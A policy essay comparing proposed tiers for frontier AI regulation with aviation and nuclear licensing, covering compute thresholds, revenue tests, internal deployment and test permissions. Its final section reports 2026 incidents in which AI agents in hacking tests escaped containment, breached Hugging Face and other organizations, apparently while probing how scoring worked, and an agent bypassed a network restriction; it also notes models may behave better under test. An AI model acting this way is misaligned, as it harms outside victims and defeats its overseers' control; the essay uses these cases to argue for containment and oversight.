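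A few unusual models can distort this method. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, and if the compute needed fell fivefold in that month, the same rate over a year would reduce it by a factor of 5¹², or 244 million. Epoch AI calls such results dubious. It also warns that developers can tune models to do well on tests without improving them as much at real work. Its best guess is that the compute needed falls tenfold each year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a lower guess, about fourfold a year, from Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

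If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, the time it takes to fall tenfold is

*t* = log 10 ÷ log *r*.

The table applies this to a capability that now takes 10²⁶ operations to train, and also shows when a single H100 processor could do the training in a year. At the speed Meta reported for Llama 3.1, one H100 performs about 1.3 × 10²² operations a year.

| Annual fall in required compute | Years until 10²⁵ operations are enough | Years until one H100 could do it in a year |
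|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 | 8.2 |
| 6 times | 1.3 | 5.0 |
| 10 times | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| 60 times | 0.6 | 2.2 |

The tenfold gap between the American and European thresholds therefore equals between seven months and two years of progress. Thermal power would be as unstable a measure only if a megawatt became at least three times as dangerous every year.

The figures for a single processor are much less certain, because they extend a short trend over a factor of almost 8,000. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to expect a slower fall for small developers. It attributes 88 percent of the efficiency gains it estimated for 2017 to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes that help more in larger training runs. These were the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer that most language models now use, and a better balance between parameters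 and data. In the paper's experiments, according to Epoch AI, a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. If most improvements work this way, small developers gain less from them. But the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, a ten-millionth of the EU's threshold, so the pattern may not hold for the models that the laws cover.

Leading developers use the same improvements. If their training compute grows fivefold a year and each operation achieves three times as much, their models improve as if compute had grown fifteenfold. A compute threshold may therefore still help a regulator find a new danger when it first appears, but it is much worse for identifying developers who reproduce that danger a year or two later with a tenth of the compute.

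Lowering the threshold would catch more of them. Heim and Koessler think it would have to fall no faster than algorithms improve, because society can adapt to abilities that were once dangerous. But each reduction also brings smaller companies and university laboratories under the rules. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that dangerous training could eventually move to small computing clusters that nobody monitors, and that compute-based rules would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics processor were enough.

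Cheaper hardware adds to the problem. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning processors doubles every 2.1 years. Because the compute required for a given capability also falls threefold each year, the cost of that capability falls about fourfold annually. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which favors using compute in regulation, acknowledged that the two trends would gradually weaken many such rules.

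A compute threshold could itself encourage developers to adopt designs that need less compute. *Beyond FLOPs*, by the lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, cites Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard transformers after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. At the same number of parameters, it would need less than a sixth of the compute. Adopting such a design is legitimate and may save a good deal of energy, but it can take a model out of the regulated tier without making it any safer. Removing seats to take an airplane out of its tier, by contrast, also reduces the number of passengers it can carry.

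### Computation after training

A trained model performs further operations each time someone uses it, a process engineers call inference. Using more operations during inference can improve the results by letting the model reason longer before answering, or make many attempts and keep the best.

*Beyond Training* suggests that a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10²⁴ in a system that relies heavily on these methods. That is a larger effect than Heim and Koessler allow for. They cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompting, are worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, and they doubt that such improvements could let a model skip several generations.

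*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that developers can cut the computation per answer tenfold by using 10 to 100 times as much compute for training. If the same tradeoff holds in reverse, cutting training compute by a factor of 100 would make each answer require 10 to 100 times as much computation. That would be ruinously expensive for a company serving millions of customers, but it might not matter to someone who needs the answers to a few dozen questions about a weapon.

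Inference compute can replace training compute only up to a point. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that gains from inference level off until researchers find ways around each plateau, so most of a 100,000-fold increase might be wasted on a model of GPT-4's level. The paper still treats inference as a serious threat to compute thresholds, because it could make a model below a threshold as powerful as some models above it.

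Adding inference compute to the threshold would be difficult because the total depends partly on how each customer uses the model. The same model could be below the threshold for one customer and above it for another. Reactors don't have this problem because their operators may not exceed the licensed power.

### Models built for one field

A single threshold also works badly across fields. According to Heim and Koessler, specialized biological tools, such as those that predict protein structures, generally need about a hundredth of the training compute that general-purpose models do. The quality of their data matters much more, and researchers know little about how their abilities grow with compute. A threshold that suits chatbots could miss all of these tools, and one low enough to include them could cover a great many laboratories.

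Biden's 2023 order tried to address this with a lower threshold for biological models. Hooker reports that one protein model, xTrimoPGLM, was trained with about six times that much compute without clearly posing more risk than earlier models. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data. Galactica-120B can work with such sequences though it was trained mainly on other data.

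California's law would not cover specialized models, however much compute they used. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn explain that a frontier model must be trained on a broad range of data using more than 10²⁶ operations, produce general outputs and be adaptable to many different tasks. A model that only designs proteins would not qualify even if its training used ten times as many operations. By contrast, the number of seats limits deaths aboard in the same way for a seaplane, a jet and an electric airplane.

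The table puts the three measures side by side.

| Test | Passenger seats | Thermal power | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the size of harm | Limits deaths on board | Largely determines decay heat and the buildup of fission products, but not sudden surges | Indirect, through capability, safeguards and access |
| Stability over time | Stable | Stable | The compute needed for a given capability probably falls several-fold a year |
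| Known in advance | Yes | Yes | Yes, as an estimate |
| Verifiable by an outsider | Yes, by counting | Yes, from instruments and records | Possible through cloud companies, but regulators mostly rely on developers' figures |
| Effect of lowering the figure to escape a tier | Fewer people at risk | Less heat and radioactive material | Usually a weaker model, unless better methods or more inference make up the difference |

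A developer can estimate training compute early and easily, which is its greatest strength and what a filter most needs. Its main weakness is that its relationship to danger changes over time, so a regulator can't leave the threshold unchanged for decades.

### Harm to outsiders

Even with a perfect measure of capability, a small developer's model would differ from a small airplane in whom it could harm. A light airplane's accidents mostly harm the few people aboard, who generally chose to fly. The dangers that Anthropic's policy framework covers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, would mostly harm people who had never used the model.

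Some harms grow with the number of users. A model that gives bad medical advice or treats job applicants unfairly will hurt fewer people if it has a thousand users than if it has a hundred million. For these harms the number of users works rather like the number of seats, and Heim and Koessler suggest combining it with compute to identify the most widely used models. But building a weapon with a model's help takes only one capable user, and the number of people the weapon kills doesn't depend on how many customers the developer has.

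A two-seater can have 100 times the rate of fatal system failures of a 200-person airliner without causing more deaths per flight hour, because it carries a hundredth as many people. Suppose a large AI developer's model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills 1,000 people, for an expected toll of 0.1 deaths a year. If a regulator let a small developer run 100 times the risk of the same disaster, the expected toll would be 10 deaths a year, because the disaster would kill as many people whichever developer caused it.

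A small developer's model may be much less likely to cause such a disaster because it is less capable. That is a good reason for lighter rules only if it is true of the particular model. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn quote the California legislature's finding in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" and might need further legislation.

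Research reactors are the better comparison, because their lighter rules depend on evidence that an accident would do little harm to people outside the site. The equivalent for AI would be evidence that a model gives an attacker little help with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack, even with the tools and computation the attacker could realistically add. Very low training compute can be part of that evidence for a general-purpose model, but a regulator would have to keep checking whether this still holds as new methods appear. For a specialized biological model, low compute would be weak evidence from the start.

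## Should a tier attach to the model, the developer or the use?

The FAA's certification tiers attach to an airplane's design, but a second set of tiers depends on the airplane's use. Part 91 of the federal aviation regulations contains the general flying rules and covers most private flights. Part 135 adds rules for charters and small scheduled services. Part 121, the strictest, covers the airlines.

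The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 110.2 Definitions* distinguishes these uses. On a charter, the customer negotiates the departure time, origin and destination. A commuter service flies at least five round trips a week on one route, on a published schedule, in propeller airplanes with at most nine passenger seats and a payload of no more than 7,500 pounds. Scheduled flights in jets or larger airplanes generally come under Part 121, which the FAA extended to 10- to 19-seat airplanes in a 1995 rule.

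### One airplane, three sets of duties

Suppose a company owns a twin-engine propeller airplane with nine passenger seats. The table shows what changes when the company uses the airplane differently.

| Duty | Private flight (Part 91) | Charter (Part 135) | Commuter service (Part 135) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain's qualifications for flying on instruments | Private certificate with multiengine and instrument ratings | Commercial certificate with the same ratings, and 1,200 hours of experience | Airline transport pilot certificate, the highest grade |
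| Most hours a pilot may fly in a year | No limit | 1,400 | 1,200 |
| Maintenance | General rules | General rules plus some Part 135 requirements | The same as for charter |

The Code of Federal Regulations sets the requirements for charter and commuter captains in *§ 135.243 Pilot in command qualifications*. A charter captain who flies only in clear weather needs just 500 hours of flying experience. The code limits flying time in *§ 135.265 Flight time limitations and rest requirements* for scheduled flights and in *§ 135.267* for unscheduled ones.

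Maintenance requirements depend on the airplane's design, so they are the same in charter and commuter service. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 135.411 Applicability*, an airplane approved for ten or more passenger seats needs a full maintenance program in either service.

The rules change more for a 19-seat airplane. A company can charter it out under Part 135 if its payload is small enough. To fly it on a regular schedule, the company needs Part 121 approval, for which not every design is eligible. Part 121 requires a certificated dispatcher for scheduled flights, who shares responsibility with the captain and can cancel a flight if it would be unsafe. Part 135 doesn't require a dispatcher, and at most companies operating under it, the captain makes the day-to-day decisions, alone or with other staff.

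The NTSB's *Safety and Industry Data Improvements for Part 135 Operations* (2024) identified 12 accidents between 2010 and 2022 in which companies had controlled or tracked their flights poorly. The accidents killed 45 people. In one, a sightseeing airplane hit a mountain near Ketchikan, Alaska, killing all nine aboard. Company procedures required the pilot and a flight scheduler to agree that the flight was safe, but the two had not discussed the weather. The NTSB wants the FAA to require dispatchers at all Part 135 companies except those with a single pilot or captain.

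Part 135 flights have had higher accident rates than airline flights, partly because of the kind of flying they do. Air ambulances fly at short notice to unfamiliar places, and many Alaskan flights serve villages with little weather reporting. The NTSB believes the traveling public deserves one level of safety, but it also wants solutions that let these operators keep providing their services.

Tiers based on use also depend on operators describing their flights honestly. In March 2018, a helicopter on a sightseeing trip over New York lost engine power and came down in the East River, killing all five passengers. According to HSToday, a trade publication, the operator flew it under an exception for aerial photography, avoiding the stricter rules for air tours. The NTSB's *Enhance Safety of Revenue Passenger-Carrying Operations* (2021) found that thousands of people a year pay to fly under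 Part 91, without the standards that apply to charters and airlines. The NTSB thinks most of them probably don't know that their flights aren't held to those standards.

Aviation law regulates the company as well. Charter companies and airlines must be certified as operators, under rules that begin with the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 119.1 Applicability*. By the time someone can buy a seat, the FAA has approved the design, the individual airplane and the company, and set rules for that kind of flight.

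### Tiers that follow the model

The EU's tier for models with systemic risk is the closest AI equivalent of a design tier. Two models with the same abilities can do the same damage whoever trained them, so there is a good case for giving their developers the same duties.

A regulator first has to decide what counts as one model. An aircraft's type certificate defines its design down to the component parts, but AI developers constantly adjust, combine and retrain their models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists some of the questions that a compute threshold raises. If a training run fails and the developer restarts it from an earlier point, does the repeated work count? Does the computation used to generate artificial training data? If a regulated model designs a more efficient successor that falls below the threshold, should the successor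 be regulated because of its origin? States could answer differently, so a model might be covered in one and not in another.

Models can also be more dangerous together than separately. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with one model that can act skilfully on its own but knows no sensitive biology, and a weaker model that has this knowledge. A tier based on either model alone would not reflect the danger of using both. A few hundred small models working as a team may also be able to do as much as one large model above the threshold.

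A capability threshold avoids some of these problems, but if finding a dangerous ability brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for it. The regulator could reduce this incentive by requiring every developer above some other threshold to test for dangerous abilities, but would then need to choose that threshold.

### Tiers that follow the developer

Ball, a policy researcher who later joined the White House science office, and Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, would select the developers to regulate by size. As an illustration, they suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They say a law could instead count only spending on computing.

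Supporters of regulating the developer compare AI companies to banks. Regulators supervise banks because a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe financial product risky. With drugs, it makes sense to regulate the product, since a drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory. An AI developer, like a bank, can create danger without changing its product, in ways that rules about the model would not cover. For example, it might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or let a foreign government steal a training method.

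Regulating the developer also avoids some of the arguments about what counts as a new model. A law could require the company to report regularly on the tests it had used and any dangerous abilities it had found in any of its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold to need updating less often than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. They leave open how strict the duties should be, from disclosure alone to the constant inspection nuclear power plants receive.

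A company might try to avoid the tier by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labor law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading developers.

The objection that a dangerous model might come from a company that spends less is harder to answer. Renting enough processors to reach 10²⁶ operations, the American compute threshold, might cost only about $140 million. A company could use twice that much compute on a single training run for $280 million and still be far below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may be inadequate if highly dangerous abilities spread to many developers. They think the leading companies would still need special rules, but admit they have no "very good answer" for everyone else.

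The American laws combine the two approaches. A company becomes a frontier developer because of a model it has trained, but many of its duties then apply to the whole company. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this a reasonable intermediate step, although it keeps the problems of counting compute.

### Tiers that follow the use

The EU's AI Act also has tiers for uses, separate from its tiers for models. Its high-risk uses include screening job applicants, assessing people's credit, grading students and helping to run critical infrastructure. Companies that supply AI systems for these purposes will have to manage the risks, document the systems and make human oversight possible. These duties would apply to a system that used a language model to rank job applicants, but not to one that used the same model to write restaurant menus.

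Assigning AI hiring systems to a tier by their use resembles the distinction between private and charter flights, and works for similar reasons. The employer is easy to identify, and applicants can't check the system for themselves. A small model can also treat them as unfairly as a large one.

Regulated uses are difficult to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan examine a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required written risk plans and impact assessments when AI made decisions with a material effect on people's access to jobs, loans, health care and other services. The definition of these decisions was so broad that an employer might have needed both documents to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. The bill could have burdened ordinary businesses more than a law covering a few large developers would, although a narrower definition would remove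 much of that burden.

Tiers based on use also do little about the most serious risks. If a model learned during training to deceive people, its users probably couldn't tell, and might be the victims. Someone who wants to build a weapon won't register for a high-risk tier, and no regulator approves each chatbot user the way the FAA certifies each charter company.

Developers can control access to some extent, as OpenAI does with Astra's hacking abilities. These private tiers of use work only while the developer controls the model. Once the developer publishes the model's parameters, anyone can run it for any purpose.

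AI regulators could follow aviation in attaching different duties to the model, the developer and the use. Tests for dangerous abilities could apply to the model, protection against theft and sabotage to the developer, and impact assessments to an employer or bank that uses the model to judge people. Legislators would still have to decide which developers to cover, and several American proposals do that partly by revenue and spending.

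### What money measures

Supporters of these tests want to spare companies that can't afford lawyers and auditors, and to concentrate a regulator's few experts on the largest developers. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, defends the FRONTIER Act's tiers partly because they are efficient. Judging a safety framework takes much more work than checking that a company followed it, so he approves of judging only the frameworks of very large developers. He describes the result as scrutiny "commensurate with the risk posed".

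Revenue is a rough guide to harms that grow with the number of users, but not to the risk that a single user builds a weapon. Revenue can also understate the number of users, because a developer that gives its model away can have millions of users and almost no revenue.

Spending is a somewhat better test than revenue because it funds the research and computing that make models more capable, and it usually comes first. King sees a loophole in the FRONTIER Act's requirement that a company meet both tests, because a research company could spend well over $10 billion before it sold anything and still not count as very large. He would make either test sufficient, as Anthropic's framework already does for companies above its compute threshold.

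Critics of revenue tests argue that equally dangerous models should face equal rules, and a simple calculation supports them. Suppose a model has a 1 in 500 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills 1,000 people, and an independent evaluation costing $5 million a year would halve that chance. The evaluation would prevent one expected death a year. If society values preventing a death at $10 million, the benefit is twice the cost, whether the developer earns $20 million a year or $20 billion. If the chance were only 1 in 10,000, the benefit would be $500,000, and the evaluation would not be worth its cost for either developer.

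Revenue does affect whether the developer can pay. The $5 million is a quarter of the smaller company's revenue and a negligible part of the larger one's. Exempting the smaller company would spare it this cost but would not reduce the risk to the public.

### Sacks and Amodei

In October 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture is when an industry or company bends regulation to its own advantage. Sacks said Anthropic was mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was hurting start-ups.

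A week later, Amodei replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025) that California's SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic had supported the exemption to protect start-ups and had proposed an early version of it. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers.

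In August 2026, Sacks repeated the charge of capture on a podcast, saying that Anthropic wanted rules only it could easily follow (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Amodei answered in a post on X that his company tries to write proposals that slow down the leading developers and give smaller competitors an advantage. He again mentioned the exemptions, along with testing plans that would be more rigorous for the most advanced models. Sacks responded that a regulatory agency would be a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license drivers. He said models would wait in long queues for approval and the United States would fall behind China.

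Low revenue exempts a frontier developer only from SB 53's heavier duties, so Amodei overstated his case when he said the law "completely" exempts companies below the revenue threshold. But a start-up that trains smaller models has no duties as a frontier developer, which is strong evidence against the claim that the law was designed to crush start-ups.

It is weaker evidence about companies just above the threshold. Kahn cites a report that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year. If complying with a law cost every covered company $10 million a year, Anthropic would pay about 0.015 percent of its revenue, while a competitor with $600 million in revenue would pay about 1.7 percent. Anthropic could gain from such a law even if it sincerely supported the law for safety reasons. More tiers would reduce this advantage, but Anthropic's June framework has only one.

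Sacks's warning about queues applies to proposals that require approval before release, but not to SB 53. Kahn, who sides with Amodei on regulation, argues that rules and competition can coexist, since San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite food safety rules that large chains probably find easier to follow. But restaurants usually don't need an inspector to approve each new dish before they sell it, so his example is weak evidence about the delays Sacks fears.

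A higher revenue threshold protects more of the companies that Sacks says he is worried about, but it also exempts more developers whose models might be dangerous, so addressing one of the two objections to revenue tests makes the other stronger.

### Standards and fees

The main safety standards in aviation and nuclear power don't depend on how much a company earns. The NRC used to consider money when deciding whether a research reactor was commercial, but only to establish the reactor's purpose.

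One aviation rule comes close to a revenue test. In isolated areas, section 135.243 lets some captains carry paying passengers in a single-engine piston airplane without an instrument rating. The flight must be in daylight and good visibility, within 250 nautical miles of the company's base. A company can't use this exception if it flies a schedule of five or more round trips a week, or if it expects more than $20,000 a year from mail contracts. The mail limit is probably a proxy for regular service. It doesn't depend on the company's other income or on whether the company could afford a better-qualified pilot.

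In 2024 the FAA required every Part 135 company to have a safety management system, a formal process for finding and controlling risks, but it excused companies with only one pilot or one captain from parts it considered impractical for them. About 550 of the 1,850 Part 135 companies are that small. A single captain can fly only so many hours, which limits how many passengers the company can endanger. A small AI developer has no such limit, because its model can run on thousands of computers at once.

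The NRC charges small businesses reduced annual fees, based partly on their receipts, for licences to use radioactive materials. It charges nonprofit universities no annual fee for their research reactors. These fee reductions and exemptions don't entitle licensees to expose people to more radiation.

An AI regulator could do the same by waiving a small developer's registration fee or paying for its independent evaluation, while requiring the same tests and safeguards as for any equally dangerous model. This would address much of the concern about cost without increasing the risk. It wouldn't help a company that lacked the staff to protect such a model from theft, so the regulator would have to help provide the security or stop the company from keeping the model.

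## Is there an AI equivalent of an experimental certificate or a research reactor licence?

An AI model can be stolen or do damage before its developer releases it. Aviation and nuclear law both have permissions for early-stage machines. The FAA keeps an experimental aircraft away from the public until its operator has shown that it is controllable. The NRC can regulate most research reactors lightly because an accident would do little harm beyond the site. A similar permission for AI would require the developer either to keep the model away from outside systems or to show that it could do little damage if it reached them.

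A permission comes with limits and an official can withdraw it, whereas an exemption only removes a duty. AI law has exemptions for work before release, a few permissions, and a growing number of reporting duties that are neither.

### How developers use unreleased models

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the organization that developed it. Such a system already does useful work, often with fewer safeguards than the public version. Companies use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, for research and development. An internal system may also be able to read the company's private code, change experimental code and start training runs.

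Companies can use a model internally for months before releasing it. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before release, and that Anthropic's staff used versions of Claude Opus 4.6 while it was still being trained. It also cites METR, an organization that tests AI models, which estimated that the best internal models in early 2026 were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

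### Exemptions and supervised tests in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has two research exemptions. Article 2(6) covers models and systems that a developer creates and uses solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) covers research, testing and development before a product goes on the market or into service. Neither limits what the model can do, requires the developer to isolate it or sets an expiry date.

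The scope of the EU AI Act's research exemptions is uncertain. Kwon and Casper read Article 2(6) as covering a system built for scientific work, such as a model with deliberate flaws that safety researchers want to study, but not one that speeds up the development of a company's next product. The Article 2(8) exemption may end when a company's employees begin to rely on a system, because the Act's definition of "putting into service" includes supplying a system for the company's own use.

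Pistillo finds a similar route for general-purpose models. To be useful inside a company, a model needs software, tools and permissions, which make it part of an AI system. Recital 97, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. But the recital excludes purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A company could plausibly claim this exclusion for a model that sorts its internal documents, but less plausibly for one that designs its next commercial model. Pistillo considers the question open.

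Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and to report serious incidents even if the model never reaches the market. But Kwon and Casper point out that the detailed report on a model's abilities and test results is due only when the developer places the model on the market. If a model stays inside the company, regulators mainly see a general description of the developer's safety procedures.

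The Act also contains true permissions. Under Article 57, a national authority can admit a company to a regulatory sandbox to develop and test an AI system for a limited time under an agreed plan. The authority supervises the work and can stop it if the company can't reduce a serious risk. The company remains liable for any damage, but it won't be fined under the Act if it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith.

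Article 60 lets companies test high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, on real people outside a sandbox. The authority must approve the company's testing plan, although in some countries the plan counts as approved if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days. A test may last up to six months and can be extended by up to six more. Participants generally have to give informed consent, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

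Like experimental flights, these tests have a stated purpose, a time limit and a warning to the people involved. But their safeguards mainly address harms such as an unfair hiring decision, which an employer can correct. Nobody can undo the theft of a model, and the victims of a cyberattack would not have consented to the test.

### American rules on internal use

In California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, "deploying" a model means making it available to a third party, so a developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report on a model it uses only internally. Before using a model "extensively" inside the company, large developers must still review the risks, including the risk that the model will get around human oversight. Neither law defines "extensively", so it could be unclear when the review is due as a model's use spreads from ten researchers to the whole engineering department.

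The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model parameters, but its ban on noncompliant deployment applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper add that officials would have to know a developer was covered before they could ask it for anything. New York's law partly solves this by making large developers register before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, but registration doesn't reveal which models a company has.

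The July text of the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, goes further because its emergency orders could suspend training or internal use. An order would normally also cover modified copies of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not escape it by retraining. After a critical safety incident, the government could require a very large developer to undergo an extra assessment. Giving a model to another company mainly to develop or evaluate it would not count as deployment, so it would not trigger a public report. Unlike an aircraft's builder, who needs permission before the first flight, a developer would not need permission under the bill before testing a model.

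Anthropic's June policy proposal would require developers' risk reports to cover any internal model substantially riskier than their released ones. Outside testers who received a model with weakened safeguards would need security proportionate to the danger. But the proposal's options for blocking a model apply to deployment, and it doesn't suggest a permit for internal use.

| Rule | What it covers before release | Main limits | Type |
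|---|---|---|---|
| EU research exemptions | Research, testing and development | None on ability or containment | Exemption |
| EU sandboxes | Supervised development and testing | Agreed plan and limited time; the authority can stop the work | Permission |
| EU real-world testing | Tests of high-risk systems on people | Approved plan, consent, six months with one extension | Permission |
| EU Code of Practice | Training and internal use | Risk assessments and incident reports | Assessment and reporting duty |
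| California and New York | Internal use by large developers | Risk review before "extensive" use; quarterly summaries | Assessment and reporting duty |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Training and internal use | Registration and quarterly summaries for large developers; emergency orders for all | Reporting duty, with a power to stop |

### Tests that reached outside systems in 2026

From July 11 to 13, AI agents in an OpenAI test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. METR published its investigation in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* The test involved about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

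Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company found on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, a week after the attack ended. OpenAI later paused some of its training for two weeks and, according to its *Path to Astra*, kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28.

Anthropic had similar failures. On July 30 it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Malicious software from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for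 several weeks.

Training can create the same danger as testing. On September 20, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

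A model that is better than expected at hacking is more likely to escape from a test of hacking, because it can use the ability being tested to get past the barriers, whereas an experimental airplane that performs better than expected is no more likely to leave its test area. Running many agents raises the risk. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting out, the chance that at least one would escape would be about 70 percent (1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰). It could be higher still if the agents shared what they learned.

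The FRONTIER Act counts "loss of control" of a model as a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt. Anthropic's proposal counts loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a break-in that injured nobody would be reportable only on another ground, such as deception of the developer.

WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes a bill that responds directly to the Hugging Face attack. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced on September 9, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop ways to track AI agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do. Better monitoring might have alerted OpenAI sooner. But as WLRN describes it, the bill would not require developers to get permission before a test.

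### Why the test stage can be the dangerous one

A prototype airliner carries a small crew, so a crash during testing usually puts fewer people at risk than a crash in airline service. An AI model under test may be the most capable one in existence, with fewer safeguards than any model the public can use, so calling it "experimental" does not justify putting it in a low tier.

Release adds some dangers, because a hundred million customers are more likely to include a would-be terrorist than a few hundred vetted employees. Other dangers are at least as great before release. An employee could steal the model, or the model could sabotage the systems it has access to. Kwon and Casper add that internal models help determine what the company builds next, so a hidden flaw in one could affect its successors.

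They contrast AI companies with nuclear facilities, where NRC inspectors work on site. Large power stations do have on-site inspectors, but research reactors only get periodic visits. The most capable unreleased models are more like the power stations. A university's small model is more like a research reactor if tests show that it adds little to what attackers can already do.

### Can a regulator learn enough from experiments?

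*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines "approval regulation", in which a company must test its product and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. The paper's main example is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A drug under study needs Investigational New Drug status, which serves much the same purpose as an experimental certificate. The company then tests the drug in phases, starting with basic toxicity in healthy people.

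Carpenter and Ezell doubt that FDA-style approval would suit frontier AI, at least for now. The FDA approves a particular molecule, but other companies can change what a model can do by training it further or connecting it to new software. Drug regulators also have long experience with harms such as liver damage, and enough patients to estimate how often these harms occur. Nobody has comparable data on AI disasters, and testers tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Financial stress tests before 2008, for example, did not consider a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also learn to behave better during tests than in ordinary use.

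Mandatory tests need enforcement too. Even in medicine, five years after the FDA approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies. US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and AI developers face far less oversight than that.

Carpenter and Ezell's point about development bears most directly on experimental permissions. A drug that fails in trials endangers almost nobody once it is shelved, but someone could steal an unreleased AI model and use it. They therefore ask whether developers should need approval for a large training run, or for the data center that holds the model, before releasing anything.

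Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval regulation. A 1906 law gave the federal government power only to inspect most drugs and remove them from the market. After crises and advances in testing, the government began requiring review before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962. Carpenter and Ezell concede that such gradual learning could fail with AI if the first disaster is severe enough.

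Most of these doubts are stronger objections to approving a model for general release than to licensing a test. A regulator approving general release has to estimate the probability of disasters that have never happened, while one licensing a test mainly has to establish what the model can access, who can use it and who is monitoring it. An inspector can check much of this, although the breaches at OpenAI and Anthropic show that expert developers can get it wrong.

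### What an AI permission would contain

A developer could need permission before connecting a model to tools or company systems if forecasts or early tests suggested that the model might be more dangerous than those already in public use. If the model might be dangerous to train or even to store, the developer would need permission before training began.

The application would state a purpose, and the permission would cover only that purpose. For example, permission to test a model's hacking ability would not let employees use the model to write the company's software. Listing the permitted tasks and systems would also avoid the argument over what counts as "extensive" use.

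Containment would be the hardest condition to meet. By default, the model would have no connection to outside networks. Aviation's rule that no single failure may be catastrophic suggests using at least two independent barriers. If each barrier failed in 1 test in 100 and the failures were independent, both would fail in 1 test in 10,000. However, one engineer's mistake could disable both, so someone outside the testing team should try to get through them before the test starts.

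Only named employees and outside testers would have access, and the fewest people would be able to use versions without safeguards. The testers would need the kind of security Anthropic proposes for them.

People who didn't report to the model's developers would monitor the test and have the power to stop it. The company would have to notify the regulator of any escape within a day or so of discovering it. This deadline is useful only if the monitoring detects escapes. Hugging Face announced the attack on it before OpenAI knew that its own agents were involved.

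The permission would expire after perhaps six months, or earlier if the model changed substantially. The EU Code already treats more computation or new tools as reasons to reassess a model, but Kwon and Casper warn that a company could dismiss each small change as immaterial. The regulator could instead measure the total change from the original model. If ten updates each raised a test score by 5 percent, the total increase would be 63 percent (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), though no single update looked important.

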